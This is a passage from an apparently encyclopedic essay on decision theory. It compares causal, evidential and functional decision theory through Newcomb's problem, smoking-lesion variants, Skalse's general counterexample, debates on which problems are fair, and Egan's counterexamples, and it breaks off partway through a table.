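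Sjölander also describes how the assumption about utility could fail. Following CDT might make people so introspective that they become unhappy, even if it recommends the best acts. An experiment that assigned theories at random would then show that following CDT does harm, but the harm wouldn't come from the acts it recommends. To apply the test properly, we have to vary what the procedure recommends and hold its other effects fixed.

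In Newcomb's problem, the theory can also affect utility through the prediction. Let Δ be how much likelier the predictor is to predict two-boxing if the policy-maker chooses CDT instead of EDT. If CDT's followers all take both boxes and EDT's followers all take one, then:

average under CDT − average under EDT = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ

So CDT does better only if Δ is below a tenth of a percentage point. The predictor in the table has a Δ of 98 percentage points. But a predictor who used only age, sex and education would have a Δ of zero, even if her record had been excellent before the policy-maker stepped in, since teaching people a new theory of choice changes none of these. To know whether a predictor belongs in Newcomb's graph or the gene version's, we need to know how she makes her predictions as well as how often she is right.

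EDT's advice would also change if the agent knew that someone had assigned her procedure at random. Smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion, and taking both boxes would no longer be evidence of the gene, so EDT would recommend smoking in the first problem and taking both boxes in the second. It would still recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction would still match her procedure. EDT would therefore agree with FDT in all three problems.

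### What does Omega read?

Caspar42 presumed that most LessWrong readers would take one box in the gene version. But he thought they would chew gum in a medical problem by Yudkowsky, where a gene called CGTA makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. The two problems seemed to him to have the same structure. He suggested that readers were adding the assumption that CGTA produces a craving which people can notice and discount. A two-boxing gene might be much harder to detect, for example if it made its carriers comfortable with causal decision theory.

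Several readers preferred to take both boxes. One compared the problem to a reflex that makes some people sneeze at bright lights. Suppose Omega pays $1,000 to anyone who doesn't sneeze at a bright light and, separately, $1,000,000 to anyone with the gene for the reflex. You should stifle the sneeze if you can, because sneezing would be evidence that you have the gene but wouldn't cause you to have it.

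The same reader also imagined a group of computer programs containing an unused constant, TMP3, which is usually "true" in programs that take one box and "false" in programs that take both. If Omega looks only at TMP3, a program can take both boxes without affecting what Omega finds, because the constant is only correlated with the decision procedure. If Omega reads the code that computes the choice, it is reading the procedure itself, so it will foresee the program taking both boxes unless it makes a mistake.

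Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction with their two calculators, which must give the same answer to a sum. The calculators might also both be pink, but that is a coincidence, and buying a green calculator in Paris wouldn't change the colour of one in Tokyo. An FDT agent takes account of correlations like the one between the answers and ignores those like the one between the colours, such as a gene's mere correlation with two-boxing.

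Whether the gene is like this may depend on how well it predicts choices. One commenter would take both boxes if it were about 70% accurate, since he would expect careful thinkers to be among the exceptions. At 99.9%, he would have to conclude that genes determine how people think in far more detail than he had believed. He would then regard "gene" as another word for the state of his brain, and might take one box. High accuracy does make it reasonable to infer that Omega is probably reading the state of his brain, but it doesn't establish this. If a gene always produced a two-boxing procedure, and Omega read only the gene, a carrier retrained to take one box would still find it empty.

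### How someone picked out the gene

Wei Dai, who proposed a precursor of FDT called updateless decision theory, replied that the answer depends on why Omega looks at that gene. Suppose, for example, that half the population has gene G, which leads them to follow procedure P. A tenth has gene C, which compels them to take both boxes. Nobody has both genes, and people with neither take one box. Omega finds the gene most common among people who take both boxes and leaves box B empty for its carriers.

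If P recommends one box, only the carriers of C take both boxes. Omega therefore looks for C, and P's followers get $1,000,000 each. If P recommends both boxes, G becomes the most common gene among two-boxers, and P's followers get $1,000 each. So the contents of their boxes depend on what P recommends, although Omega never reads P.

Suppose that Omega picked G at random from a list of human genes, and that G just happens to correlate with two-boxing. Carriers of G then find box B empty whatever P recommends, so P should recommend taking the extra $1,000. Wei Dai thinks this is the true counterpart of the medical problems, since nothing searched for a gene correlated with chewing gum in order to give its carriers abscesses. He thinks people are drawn to one-boxing in the gene version because they imagine Omega searching for the gene.

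Caspar42 objected that Omega always looks at the two-boxing gene in his problem, just as CGTA always causes abscesses. He also wondered whether Wei Dai's reasoning would apply to gum. If you refrain, everyone who follows your theory refrains, so perhaps they turn out not to have CGTA. But followers with CGTA would still have it if they stopped chewing gum. The correlation between chewing gum and the gene would weaken, but nobody's risk of an abscess would change.

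The search example also shows a limit of random assignment. If an experimenter retrained a single follower of P, G would stay as common among two-boxers as before, and that follower would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The dependence appears only if we change P's answer for all its followers. The table's figures for the gene version assume that Omega picked its gene beforehand, for reasons unrelated to how these players choose.

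The sure-thing principle gives an argument for taking both boxes that doesn't use how Omega chose the gene. You would take both whichever variant a test revealed, so you should take both without the test. When the gene is like TMP3, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes after the test, and only EDT recommends taking one box without it. You can make the same argument about the original Newcomb's problem by imagining that you look inside box B, but FDT doesn't recommend taking both boxes whatever you see there. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million.

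### Are the lesion and Newcomb's problem alike?

Causal decision theorists can accept every figure in the table but deny that the last column matters to the agent choosing. An experimenter can assign a procedure before the prediction, but the agent chooses after it. If someone retrained her while she stood in front of the boxes, a two-boxing procedure would earn her $1,000 more than a one-boxing procedure, as in the middle column. Schwarz grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximise its utility over its lifetime, but he doesn't think the answer tells us which choice is rational in a particular situation.

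On this view, only an intervention on the act matters, so the smoking lesion problem and Newcomb's problem are alike. Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent can't consistently smoke and take one box. Joyce and others use the similarity to argue for two-boxing, on the grounds that abstaining from smoking is plainly irrational and taking one box is the same mistake.

Some evidentialists accept the similarity and draw the opposite conclusion. One of Caspar42's readers said that he would take one box and wouldn't smoke, and that he had never seen a real refutation of EDT. He asked people to imagine being Omega and playing against deterministic programs that can't read their own code. Omega fills the box if the code will lead to one-boxing. A program didn't choose its code, just as a person didn't choose her genes, but a program that takes one box still gets the million. He saw no difference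 between Omega reading the code and Omega reading a gene.

The difference is what would have to change for the agent to choose differently. If two programs get the same inputs and one takes both boxes while the other takes one, their code must differ. A person with the two-boxing gene could take one box and still have the gene, unless the gene completely determines her choice. The reader was mostly discussing a perfect correlation, where no actual carrier ever takes one box, and there it is harder to say whether a carrier would still have had the gene if she had taken one box.

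FDT separates the problems, as the last column of the table does, but one needn't give up causal decision theory to do so. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, says that he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976, and then came to think that causal decision theorists should take one box. He distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. By a decision he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. In the graph that Eells used for Newcomb's problem, an unknown factor influences both the decision and the prediction:

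boxes taken ← decision ← unknown factor → prediction

Once the agent knows her own decision, her act tells her nothing more about the unknown factor, and she should take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause:

boxes taken ← decision → prediction

All these arrows are ordinary causal arrows running forward in time. If we leave the decision out of the graph, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the prediction. Spohn treats that arrow as shorthand for the common cause, so an agent can take it into account without believing in backward causation.

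Spohn compares three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, you shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining is useless and you should smoke. If the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking, he argues that you shouldn't have the desire. A rational person wouldn't have it, he says, and so wouldn't smoke. He uses Eells's graph for the gene story and his own for the story about the harmful desire. He therefore agrees with FDT that you should smoke in the lesion problem and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

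Spohn develops the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. At noon, then, there seems to be no reason to drink it, and if you foresee this, it is hard to form the intention. Spohn answers that the scientist is asking you to decide before midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Your decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. The rational person therefore decides to drink, gets the money, and drinks the toxin without reconsidering.

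This fits Newcomb's problem less well, since a player may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along by being rational, and that deliberating shows her this. He thinks people can be committed to a decision before they consider it, just as they have a view about whether there are polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that Spohn's suggestion contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. A player who did so after the prediction would have decided too late to influence it.

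An agent's decision procedure, unlike her decision, can exist before she has heard of the problem. FDT therefore doesn't need to assume that she decided early. But it requires her to consider what would have happened if that procedure had given a different answer, and it isn't clear that this makes sense.

### If the theory had recommended something else

A player stands in front of an empty box B and wonders what would happen if she took only that box. Schwarz thinks the natural answer in English is that she would get an empty box. He mentions Terry Horgan's point that, if the predictor is very reliable, we can also read the question as asking what must have happened earlier for her to take one box. On that reading, she would get a million. Yudkowsky and Soares need an answer of the second kind, and they get it by supposing that FDT, regarded as a mathematical function, has a different output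 for her problem, not by supposing that she acts differently.

If the function's output is in fact "one box", supposing that it is "both boxes" is like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13. Schwarz knows of no good model of how to reason from such suppositions, and he raises several difficulties:

- In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT had recommended both boxes, box B would have been empty, but by the same reasoning it would have contained a million dollars.
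- An agent who makes the supposition while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic may no longer have coherent probabilities, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false.
- It is unclear how far the change would spread. If FDT had given a different answer to this problem, would it also have answered other problems differently? If so, it might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

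Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason from logically impossible suppositions. They reply that people seem able to do it. Mathematicians, for example, can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This reply helps with an agent who hasn't yet worked out what FDT recommends, since she is also uncertain about a mathematical fact. It helps less once she knows the answer, when she must still evaluate the option she knows FDT rejects.

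We could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would have happened if the agent had used a different procedure. People change how they decide, so neither Sjölander's policy-maker nor an experimenter who assigns procedures at random involves a contradiction. Schwarz similarly suggests that an agent might suppose she is the kind of person who chooses a certain option. But then we have to say whose procedure changes.

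In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in the same way choose separately whether to cooperate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose both follow a procedure that leads them to defect. If an experimenter retrains only one twin to cooperate, that twin gets nothing. If the experimenter retrains both, each gets $1,000,000. Under FDT, each twin considers what would happen if the procedure's answer changed for both of them, while a causal theorist considers only a change in one twin's choice.

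Schwarz describes a case in which a change for everyone seems far too broad. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would prefer a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

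The proposed test gives the same result here as in Newcomb's problem. The outcome the man wants to avoid would have been more likely if his procedure had given a different answer. But he already exists, and he could spare himself the misery by remaining childless. A defender of FDT might accept the advice to have children, as she accepts leaving $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Someone who finds both pieces of advice absurd will conclude that a harm can depend on a procedure's answer without giving the agent any reason to act differently. So the test can show that a theory's advice isn't responsible for a harm, but when the harm does depend on the advice, we still have to argue about whether the advice was wrong.

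### When nothing is left to intervene on

Intervening on the act is also problematic if the common cause completely determines what the agent does. Suppose a gene fixes her procedure and her procedure fixes her act. We then have to imagine something her situation rules out when we ask what would happen if she had the same gene but acted differently.

One of Caspar42's readers proposed adding a node for free will, which would influence the agent's decision independently of her genes. With that node, he would take one box and smoke. Without it, he thought, she might as well not deliberate, because deliberating would make no difference. Another reader replied that a chess program is deterministic, but it will play badly if it stops looking ahead. The program's calculations are part of what determines its move, and the same is true of a person's deliberation if her genes affect her decision through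 it.

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (Schwarz 2017) raises the issue against Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's 1994 suggestion that EDT and CDT use the same formula but disagree about what the agent should condition on. The evidentialist conditions on taking one box, while the causal theorist conditions on an intervention that makes her take one box. In Meek and Glymour's causal models, an intervention is an event that influences the act independently of the act's other causes.

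Schwarz points out that there may be no such event. Suppose an agent's character completely determines how many boxes she takes, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it can't observe her character perfectly. Then there is no intervention to condition on. Schwarz insists that the agent still has a choice in the sense that matters. Robots face decisions too, and hardly anyone thinks they have free will that escapes causation.

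Even when such an event exists, it may be the wrong thing to condition on. If random electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box, they satisfy the technical definition of an intervention. But she doesn't control them, and they don't respond to what she believes or wants, so it would be odd to assess her options by what to expect when they occur.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern considers how a two-boxer might defend Meek and Glymour's approach. If the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem were an intervention, the predictor couldn't predict it. Since the predictor is reliable and the agent has no reason to think she is an exception, she should conclude she probably isn't intervening. The two-boxer can say that an agent who isn't intervening isn't making a genuine choice, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent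 should ignore the possibility that her choice isn't genuine and take both boxes. An evidentialist can reply that this is advice for a situation the agent is almost certain she isn't in.

Another problem remains even if every choice is an intervention. Schwarz gives a numerical example of it, based on earlier work by Stern, which we can apply to smoking. Suppose that the agent belongs to one of two populations, and thinks that each is equally likely. In one, 90% of people freely choose to smoke and 90% get cancer. In the other, both figures are 10%. Within each population, freely choosing to smoke is independent of getting cancer. But if she freely chooses to smoke, she should become 90% confident that she belongs to the first population. Her probability of cancer is then:

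0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If she freely abstains, her probability of cancer is 18%. With the usual payoffs, the expected value of smoking is $181,000 and that of abstaining is $820,000. So she will abstain if she conditions on her intervention, even though smoking doesn't cause cancer and is $1,000 better in either population. An act treated as free from one common cause can still be evidence about which causal model is correct.

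To solve this, Stern suggests that her choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance just before she makes it. She would then have a 50% chance of smoking whichever population she belonged to, so choosing to smoke would be no evidence of which one she was in. Stern argues that a constraint of roughly this kind would rescue Meek and Glymour's idea, but he doesn't claim to have shown that we should accept it. People's upbringing and personality often dispose them to choose in a particular way, and few would say that they aren't really choosing.

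Schwarz thinks causal decision theorists can do without interventions. Following Lewis and Brian Skyrms, they can list the hypotheses about what the agent can't influence, calculate the expected utility of each act under each hypothesis, and average the results using the probabilities she gives the hypotheses before choosing:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × EU(a given K), summed over the hypotheses K

In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that box B is full and that it is empty. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better under each, so it is better on average, whatever probability she gives to the box being full. In the example of the two populations, the hypotheses are that she belongs to the first and that she belongs to the second, and smoking is again $1,000 better under each. In both cases, she can compare her options without supposing that anything interrupts the causes of her choice.

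This works as long as the agent could take either option under every hypothesis. With a fallible predictor, some people find a full box and take both. If the predictor were perfect, nobody would, and the value of taking both boxes when box B is full would be undefined, because the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. The same would happen in the gene version if the gene fixed every carrier's choice and the hypotheses specified who had it. Schwarz notes in his discussion of FDT that some philosophers reject the usual definition and allow probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. Causal decision theorists can then still say what a player would get by taking both boxes from a perfect predictor who had filled box B.

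## Problems designed to make a chosen theory fail

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a method for constructing a case against any decision theory. The method uses only two boxes and the theory's own advice, with no lesion or gene.

### Skalse's two boxes

Call the theory X. You may take either box, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise it holds $2,000. You know this rule. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory permits at least one option in every problem, so there are three possibilities:

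| X permits | Opaque box holds | X's followers get | A rival's followers can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

If X permits only one of the boxes, followers of a rival theory can earn $1,000 more by taking the other. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty. Followers of X who take the transparent box then do as well as anyone, but X also lets them take the opaque box or toss a coin. Followers of a rival theory that requires the transparent box never earn less than followers of X, and sometimes earn more.

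Someone could patch X by adding an instruction to take the transparent box in this problem. (Skalse has the patched theory recommend the opaque box, but that box is empty under his own rule.) The patch only helps in this problem, because a critic can fill another pair of boxes according to what the patched theory permits. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the critic can include those beliefs in the rule for filling the boxes.

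Suppose X is EDT. An agent who knows she follows EDT can reason that if she took the opaque box, EDT would have to permit taking it, so the box would be empty. She therefore takes the transparent box, which contains $1,000. A causal decision theorist facing the same boxes can work out that EDT recommends the transparent box, so he concludes that the opaque box is full and takes the $2,000.

If X is CDT, its followers have a stranger difficulty. CDT permits taking the opaque box if the agent thinks it is at least 50% likely to be full. Suppose the rule refers to her beliefs when she chooses. If she is sure the box is full, CDT permits taking it, so it is empty. If she is sure it is empty, CDT forbids taking it, so it is full. She therefore can't be both certain and right about the box, and has to choose before she has worked out everything that follows from what she knows. Skalse says that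 setting up the problem requires only that someone can compute what X permits, which must be possible if anyone is to use X. Whoever fills the boxes can compute what CDT permits, but the agent can't use the same result without changing the beliefs it was based on.

### The same boxes for everyone

A chooser's payoff depends only on whether she takes the opaque box or the transparent one, so the problem doesn't penalize people for holding X. Whoever fills the boxes needs to know only what X permits, not who will choose or which theory she follows.

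Two-boxers can't use their excuse from Newcomb's problem here, because a follower of X and her rival have exactly the same options. Skalse adds that nobody has to predict the chooser, so doubts about whether reliable prediction is possible don't apply either.

An argument from bad outcomes works only if different advice would have helped and the followers had a better option. Skalse's boxes meet only one of these conditions when X recommends the transparent box. The followers could have had $2,000 by taking the other box. But if X had permitted that, the box would have been empty. Newcomb's problem is the other way round:

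| Case | Would different advice have helped? | Did the followers have a better option? |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion that makes people follow X | No | No |
| Newcomb's problem, for CDT | Yes | Causal decision theorists say no |
| Skalse's boxes, if X permits only the transparent box | No | Yes |
| Smoking lesion, for plain EDT | Yes | Yes |

If X permits only the opaque box, Skalse's boxes meet both conditions and count against X, since its followers would have had $1,000 if X had recommended the transparent box instead. So the recipe identifies some theories that give bad advice. But even when a theory gives the best advice it could have, its followers still earn less than its rival's.

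### Three defences of X

X's defenders could call the problem unfair and leave it out of the comparison. Skalse replies that they would then need a principle that excludes it, and the obvious ones don't. A rule against unwinnable problems doesn't exclude it, because followers of the rival theory win it. Neither does a rule against problems that directly reward or punish people for the theory they follow.

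They could also deny that X's followers and the rival's followers face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be the same:

- physically: the same states, acts and consequences, with the same utilities
- experientially: the agents make the same observations before choosing
- epistemically: the agents give the same probability to every proposition

The two followers are in the same physical situation and have the same experiences. But if both know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about how likely the opaque box is to be full if they take it, because taking it is a sign that X permits taking it only when the taker follows X. So if two people face the same problem only when their beliefs match, nobody has outperformed X in any one problem.

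Defenders who argue this way have to give up some comparisons they may want to keep. An evidentialist and a causal decision theorist who know their own theories can each predict what they will do in Newcomb's problem, and so infer what is probably in the box. Their beliefs differ, so by the same standard they aren't facing the same problem, though they might be if neither could predict her own choice. The evidentialist then can't point to her greater winnings as support for her theory. Skalse thinks some people will find this undesirable. Weatherson's reply to Ahmed about Wells's coin game makes a similar point.

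Taken literally, the standard is also far too strict. Two people who know that they follow different theories assign different probabilities to "I follow EDT", so they would never face the same problem, even when choosing between $1 and $2. A defender of X would have to count only beliefs that bear on the payoffs. We could then compare the two people's choices between $1 and $2, but we still couldn't compare their choices in Newcomb's problem if they know their own theories.

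A bolder defence accepts that the problem is the same and that the rival earns more, but maintains that X is still right, just as buying a lottery ticket can be irrational even if the ticket wins. Skalse points out that the comparison doesn't quite fit, since the buyer lacks information about the draw, whereas the agent's knowledge logically settles what is in the boxes. He suggests a better reason to think X is right to recommend the transparent box, which is that X's followers get $1,000 if it does and nothing if it recommends the opaque box.

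But the rival's followers don't seem to make a mistake by taking the $2,000. If they don't, which choice is rational depends on which theory the chooser already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects that it would amount to saying that the two people face different problems.

This defence involves judging X's advice by what X's followers would get if X advised something else. Anyone who uses it to defend CDT from Skalse's boxes also needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

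### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every setting. They hope instead for a theory that matches or beats every rival in fair problems, and think FDT may be that theory. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) requires that payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithm. For example, paying $10 to anyone who chooses option X over option Y is fair, but it would be unfair to pay only those who choose X because it comes earlier in the alphabet, since someone who chooses X to get the money would get nothing.

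A policy covers what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who sends a letter only if she predicts that the victim would pay. People who would refuse never get the letter. Their payoff depends on how they would respond to a letter they haven't seen, which Yudkowsky's definition allows. Newcomb's problem is also fair under both definitions, since only the predicted choice matters.

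The definitions work well for a problem in which a demon fines everyone who follows EDT. They classify it as unfair because an evidential decision theorist and a causal decision theorist can do exactly the same thing and end up with different amounts of money.

Skalse's boxes meet the definitions of a fair problem, at least when X is a theory whose followers can have accurate beliefs about the boxes. Two people who take the same box always get the same amount. So, as the definitions are worded, no theory can match every rival in every fair problem.

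Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. They find this intuitively unfair to Fiona, and would compare her results in this game with Carl's in a matching game where players have to act differently from Carl. But they don't know a principled way to find the matching problem in general, or whether one always exists.

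In the matching problem for Skalse's boxes, each person faces boxes filled according to her own theory. Everyone whose theory recommends the transparent box gets $1,000, everyone whose theory recommends the opaque box gets nothing, and nobody gets $2,000, so the sensible theories tie. But this version is much more like Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because the opaque box is always empty for people whose theory lets them take it. A causal decision theorist could complain that those who take the transparent box pass up $2,000. Changing the problem removes X's special disadvantage, but it brings back the old argument about which options the chooser really has.

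Another repair, excluding any problem whose description mentions a particular theory, is too easy to evade. Someone could use a program to decide what to put in the opaque box, without knowing that the program computes what EDT permits. Her description of the problem wouldn't mention EDT, but EDT's followers would still do worse than their rivals.

A problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and belief in a particular theory is harder to classify. If payoffs in a fair problem could depend only on behaviour, this problem would be unfair, but so would the ordinary smoking lesion and many perfectly good decision problems that include a coin toss. It is more sensible to let payoffs depend on background facts too, as long as people with the same background who act alike have the same prospects. The lesion problem is then fair, because a carrier's risk of cancer doesn't depend on her theory.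 The problem in which a demon fines evidentialists is still unfair, because retraining an evidentialist to hold another theory would save her from the fine.

Even so, the theory's followers get cancer far more often than other people. A problem can therefore be fair in this sense even though its average results don't show whether any theory gives good advice.

### "Evil" decision problems

Contributors to LessWrong were arguing about problems like Skalse's by 2012. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post by the user drnickbone, presents two such problems for timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. In one, Omega says it has simulated a TDT agent facing this problem and put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the simulated agent took only that box. A real TDT agent treats her choice as linked to the simulation's, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out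 that the simulated agent took only box B, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000.

The other problem has ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. Omega has put the money in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to choose, or in the lowest-numbered of these if several tie. The TDT agent does best by choosing at random, with a 10% chance for each box. But then all ten tie, so the money is in box 1, and followers of other theories can take it. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning falls to 1%. Choosing at random, the usual way to beat someone who anticipates your choice, therefore doesn't protect a theory from this kind of problem.

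The post calls both problems at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes. Some readers disagreed. One said that only a TDT agent has to wonder whether she is the simulation, so she has less information than everyone else because of her theory, not because of anything she does. This is close to the reply about epistemic states that Skalse later considered.

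Other readers tried to solve the problem by distinguishing the agent from the simulation. Suppose Alice and Bob are the same program except for a comment containing the name, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob knows he isn't the simulation, so he can take both boxes. Another participant objected that if variants of TDT treat themselves as separate, they may stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The participant added that each variant, including Bob, still does worse than the others when Omega simulates that exact variant.

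A participant in the same discussion described a version from a follow-up post that treats the two theories alike. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The CDT agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one. The box is therefore full half the time, and the averages are:

- TDT agent: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
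- CDT agent: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

(The participant gives $500,500 for the CDT agent, which is a slip.) So CDT earns more, even though Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory. But both agents would have received $1,000,000 every time if CDT had also recommended one box, and $1,000 if TDT had also recommended two. Whatever the other theory recommends, each theory's followers gain $499,000 on average when their own theory recommends one box. Another reader concluded that the CDT agent makes a mistake that costs the TDT agent more than it costs the CDT agent. A causal decision theorist would deny that it is a mistake. Either way, CDT's followers ending up $1,000 ahead doesn't show which advice was better.

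In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar42 asked about the gene version of Newcomb's problem. One reader called it to some extent an "evil decision problem". Caspar42 replied that it seemed no more evil than Newcomb's problem, and that for any theory, anyone can devise a problem on which it loses. He asked whether the reader thought he had designed this one to punish CDT and TDT.

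The reader then explained that one constructs an evil problem for TDT by finding out what TDT agents do and setting the hidden facts so that doing it is a poor choice. Once in place, the hidden facts needn't refer to TDT. In the gene version, the gene works like a flag attached to a decision theory, and the contents of the box depend on the flag. The reader considered it a redeeming feature that the other choice has its own flag, with its own setting of the box.

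This explains why the definitions of fairness work so poorly for Skalse's boxes. They are based on how the payoffs depend on what people do, but the unfairness comes from how the designer chose the payoffs. Two problems could have identical payoffs even if one arose by chance and the other was designed by someone who studied a theory in order to defeat it.

Another reader denied that the gene version was evil, arguing that anyone who takes one box gets the reward, whatever process led to the choice. That is true of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but in the gene version it is true only if the gene and the choice always go together.

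### Ranking theories by their earnings

Skalse's recipe is as general as the story about the heart condition, but it supports an equally general conclusion: for every theory, there is some problem in which a rival theory's followers can earn more. That conclusion isn't plainly false, so the recipe doesn't prove too much. It would prove too much only if a critic also inferred that the chosen theory is mistaken.

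It also doesn't follow that all theories are equally good. A rival that beats X in a problem designed to make X fail may do badly in others. For example, a theory could recommend something X forbids whenever there is such an option. Its followers get $2,000 from Skalse's boxes if X permits only the transparent one. But if X correctly requires taking $2 rather than $1, its rival's followers take the $1. A reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* made the same point about someone who always does the opposite of a traditional rationalist. This person takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but does very badly when choosing between different amounts of cake.

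There is no neutral way to rank theories by their total earnings across all problems, because the total depends on how much weight each problem gets. A critic can invent as many problems as she likes in which TDT loses, just by changing the number of boxes, and a defender of TDT can do the same to any rival theory. We could weight problems by how often agents will meet them, and *Problematic Problems for TDT* asks whether predictors are more likely to present people with Newcomb's problem than with problems aimed at TDT. But the answer depends on the environment, and a different environment might favour a different theory.

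A theory also has to give good advice in problems that are rigged against it. One participant in that discussion imagined Newcomb's problem with an extra $1 billion for CDT agents, whatever they choose. If the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000,001,000, while a TDT agent takes one and leaves with $1,000,000. If TDT had recommended both boxes, its followers would have left with $1,000. The participant distinguished winning as much as you can from winning the most of all possible agents. TDT's followers can't win the most here, even by copying the CDT agents' choice.

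## Common-cause cases that do challenge causal decision theory

A theory fails in Skalse's box case only because someone fills the boxes based on what that theory recommends. Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; journal version 2007) gives a recipe for counterexamples to CDT that don't require anyone to know what CDT recommends. The recipe starts from cases like the smoking lesion, which had persuaded many philosophers, including Egan, to give up EDT for CDT.

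### Egan's recipe

Take a case in which a common cause produces both an act and a harm. Then change the story so that the common cause, instead of doing the harm itself, makes the act harmful:

- original case: act ← cause → harm
- Egan's version: cause → act, and act → harm if the cause is present

In Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him would be very good for her, but missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about attempts on his life and resents them. If she doesn't shoot, her life will stay tolerable. She has been practising, her gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him. But she also knows that a certain brain lesion tends to make people both attempt murder and aim badly when they shoot. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

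Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. His example requires only that Mary thinks a hit is more likely than not before she chooses, and less likely than not given that she shoots. Suppose these probabilities are 80% and 20%. Shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 if she uses the first, and −6 if she uses the second. CDT uses the first, so it recommends shooting.

The Psychopath Button case, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Egan, has the same form. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live alongside them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Before choosing, he thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, so CDT tells him to press. Egan's argument needs only one successful case, and he reports that almost everyone thinks Paul shouldn't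 press, though some people don't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot.

CDT weights each hypothesis K about what the agent's acts would cause by P(K), so it uses the same probabilities for every act. EDT instead uses P(K | a), the probability of K given the act. In the smoking lesion, CDT's weighting stops the agent from treating smoking as a reason to fear cancer. In the Murder Lesion, it stops Mary from taking account of what shooting would reveal about her aim. Egan concludes that CDT can tell people to do what they confidently expect will cause the worse outcome. He regards this as fatal to CDT but has no other theory to offer.

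The same problem can arise without a common cause. Suppose an infallible oracle tells you that a rabid dog will bite you. Egan thinks you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs would be pointless, because you already know it won't prevent the bite. CDT can still recommend poisoning them if you are confident that doing so would leave no dog to bite you.

### A rare gene that makes smoking dangerous

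Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* applies the recipe to smoking. A rare gene causes people to smoke and also makes smokers vulnerable to cancer. Suppose that one person in 2,000 has the gene. All carriers smoke, and so does one in 2,000 of everyone else. Smoking raises a carrier's risk of cancer from 1% to 99%, while everyone else has a 1% risk whether or not they smoke. In a population of 4,000,000, this gives:

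| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Have the gene | 2,000 people, 1,980 cancers | Nobody |
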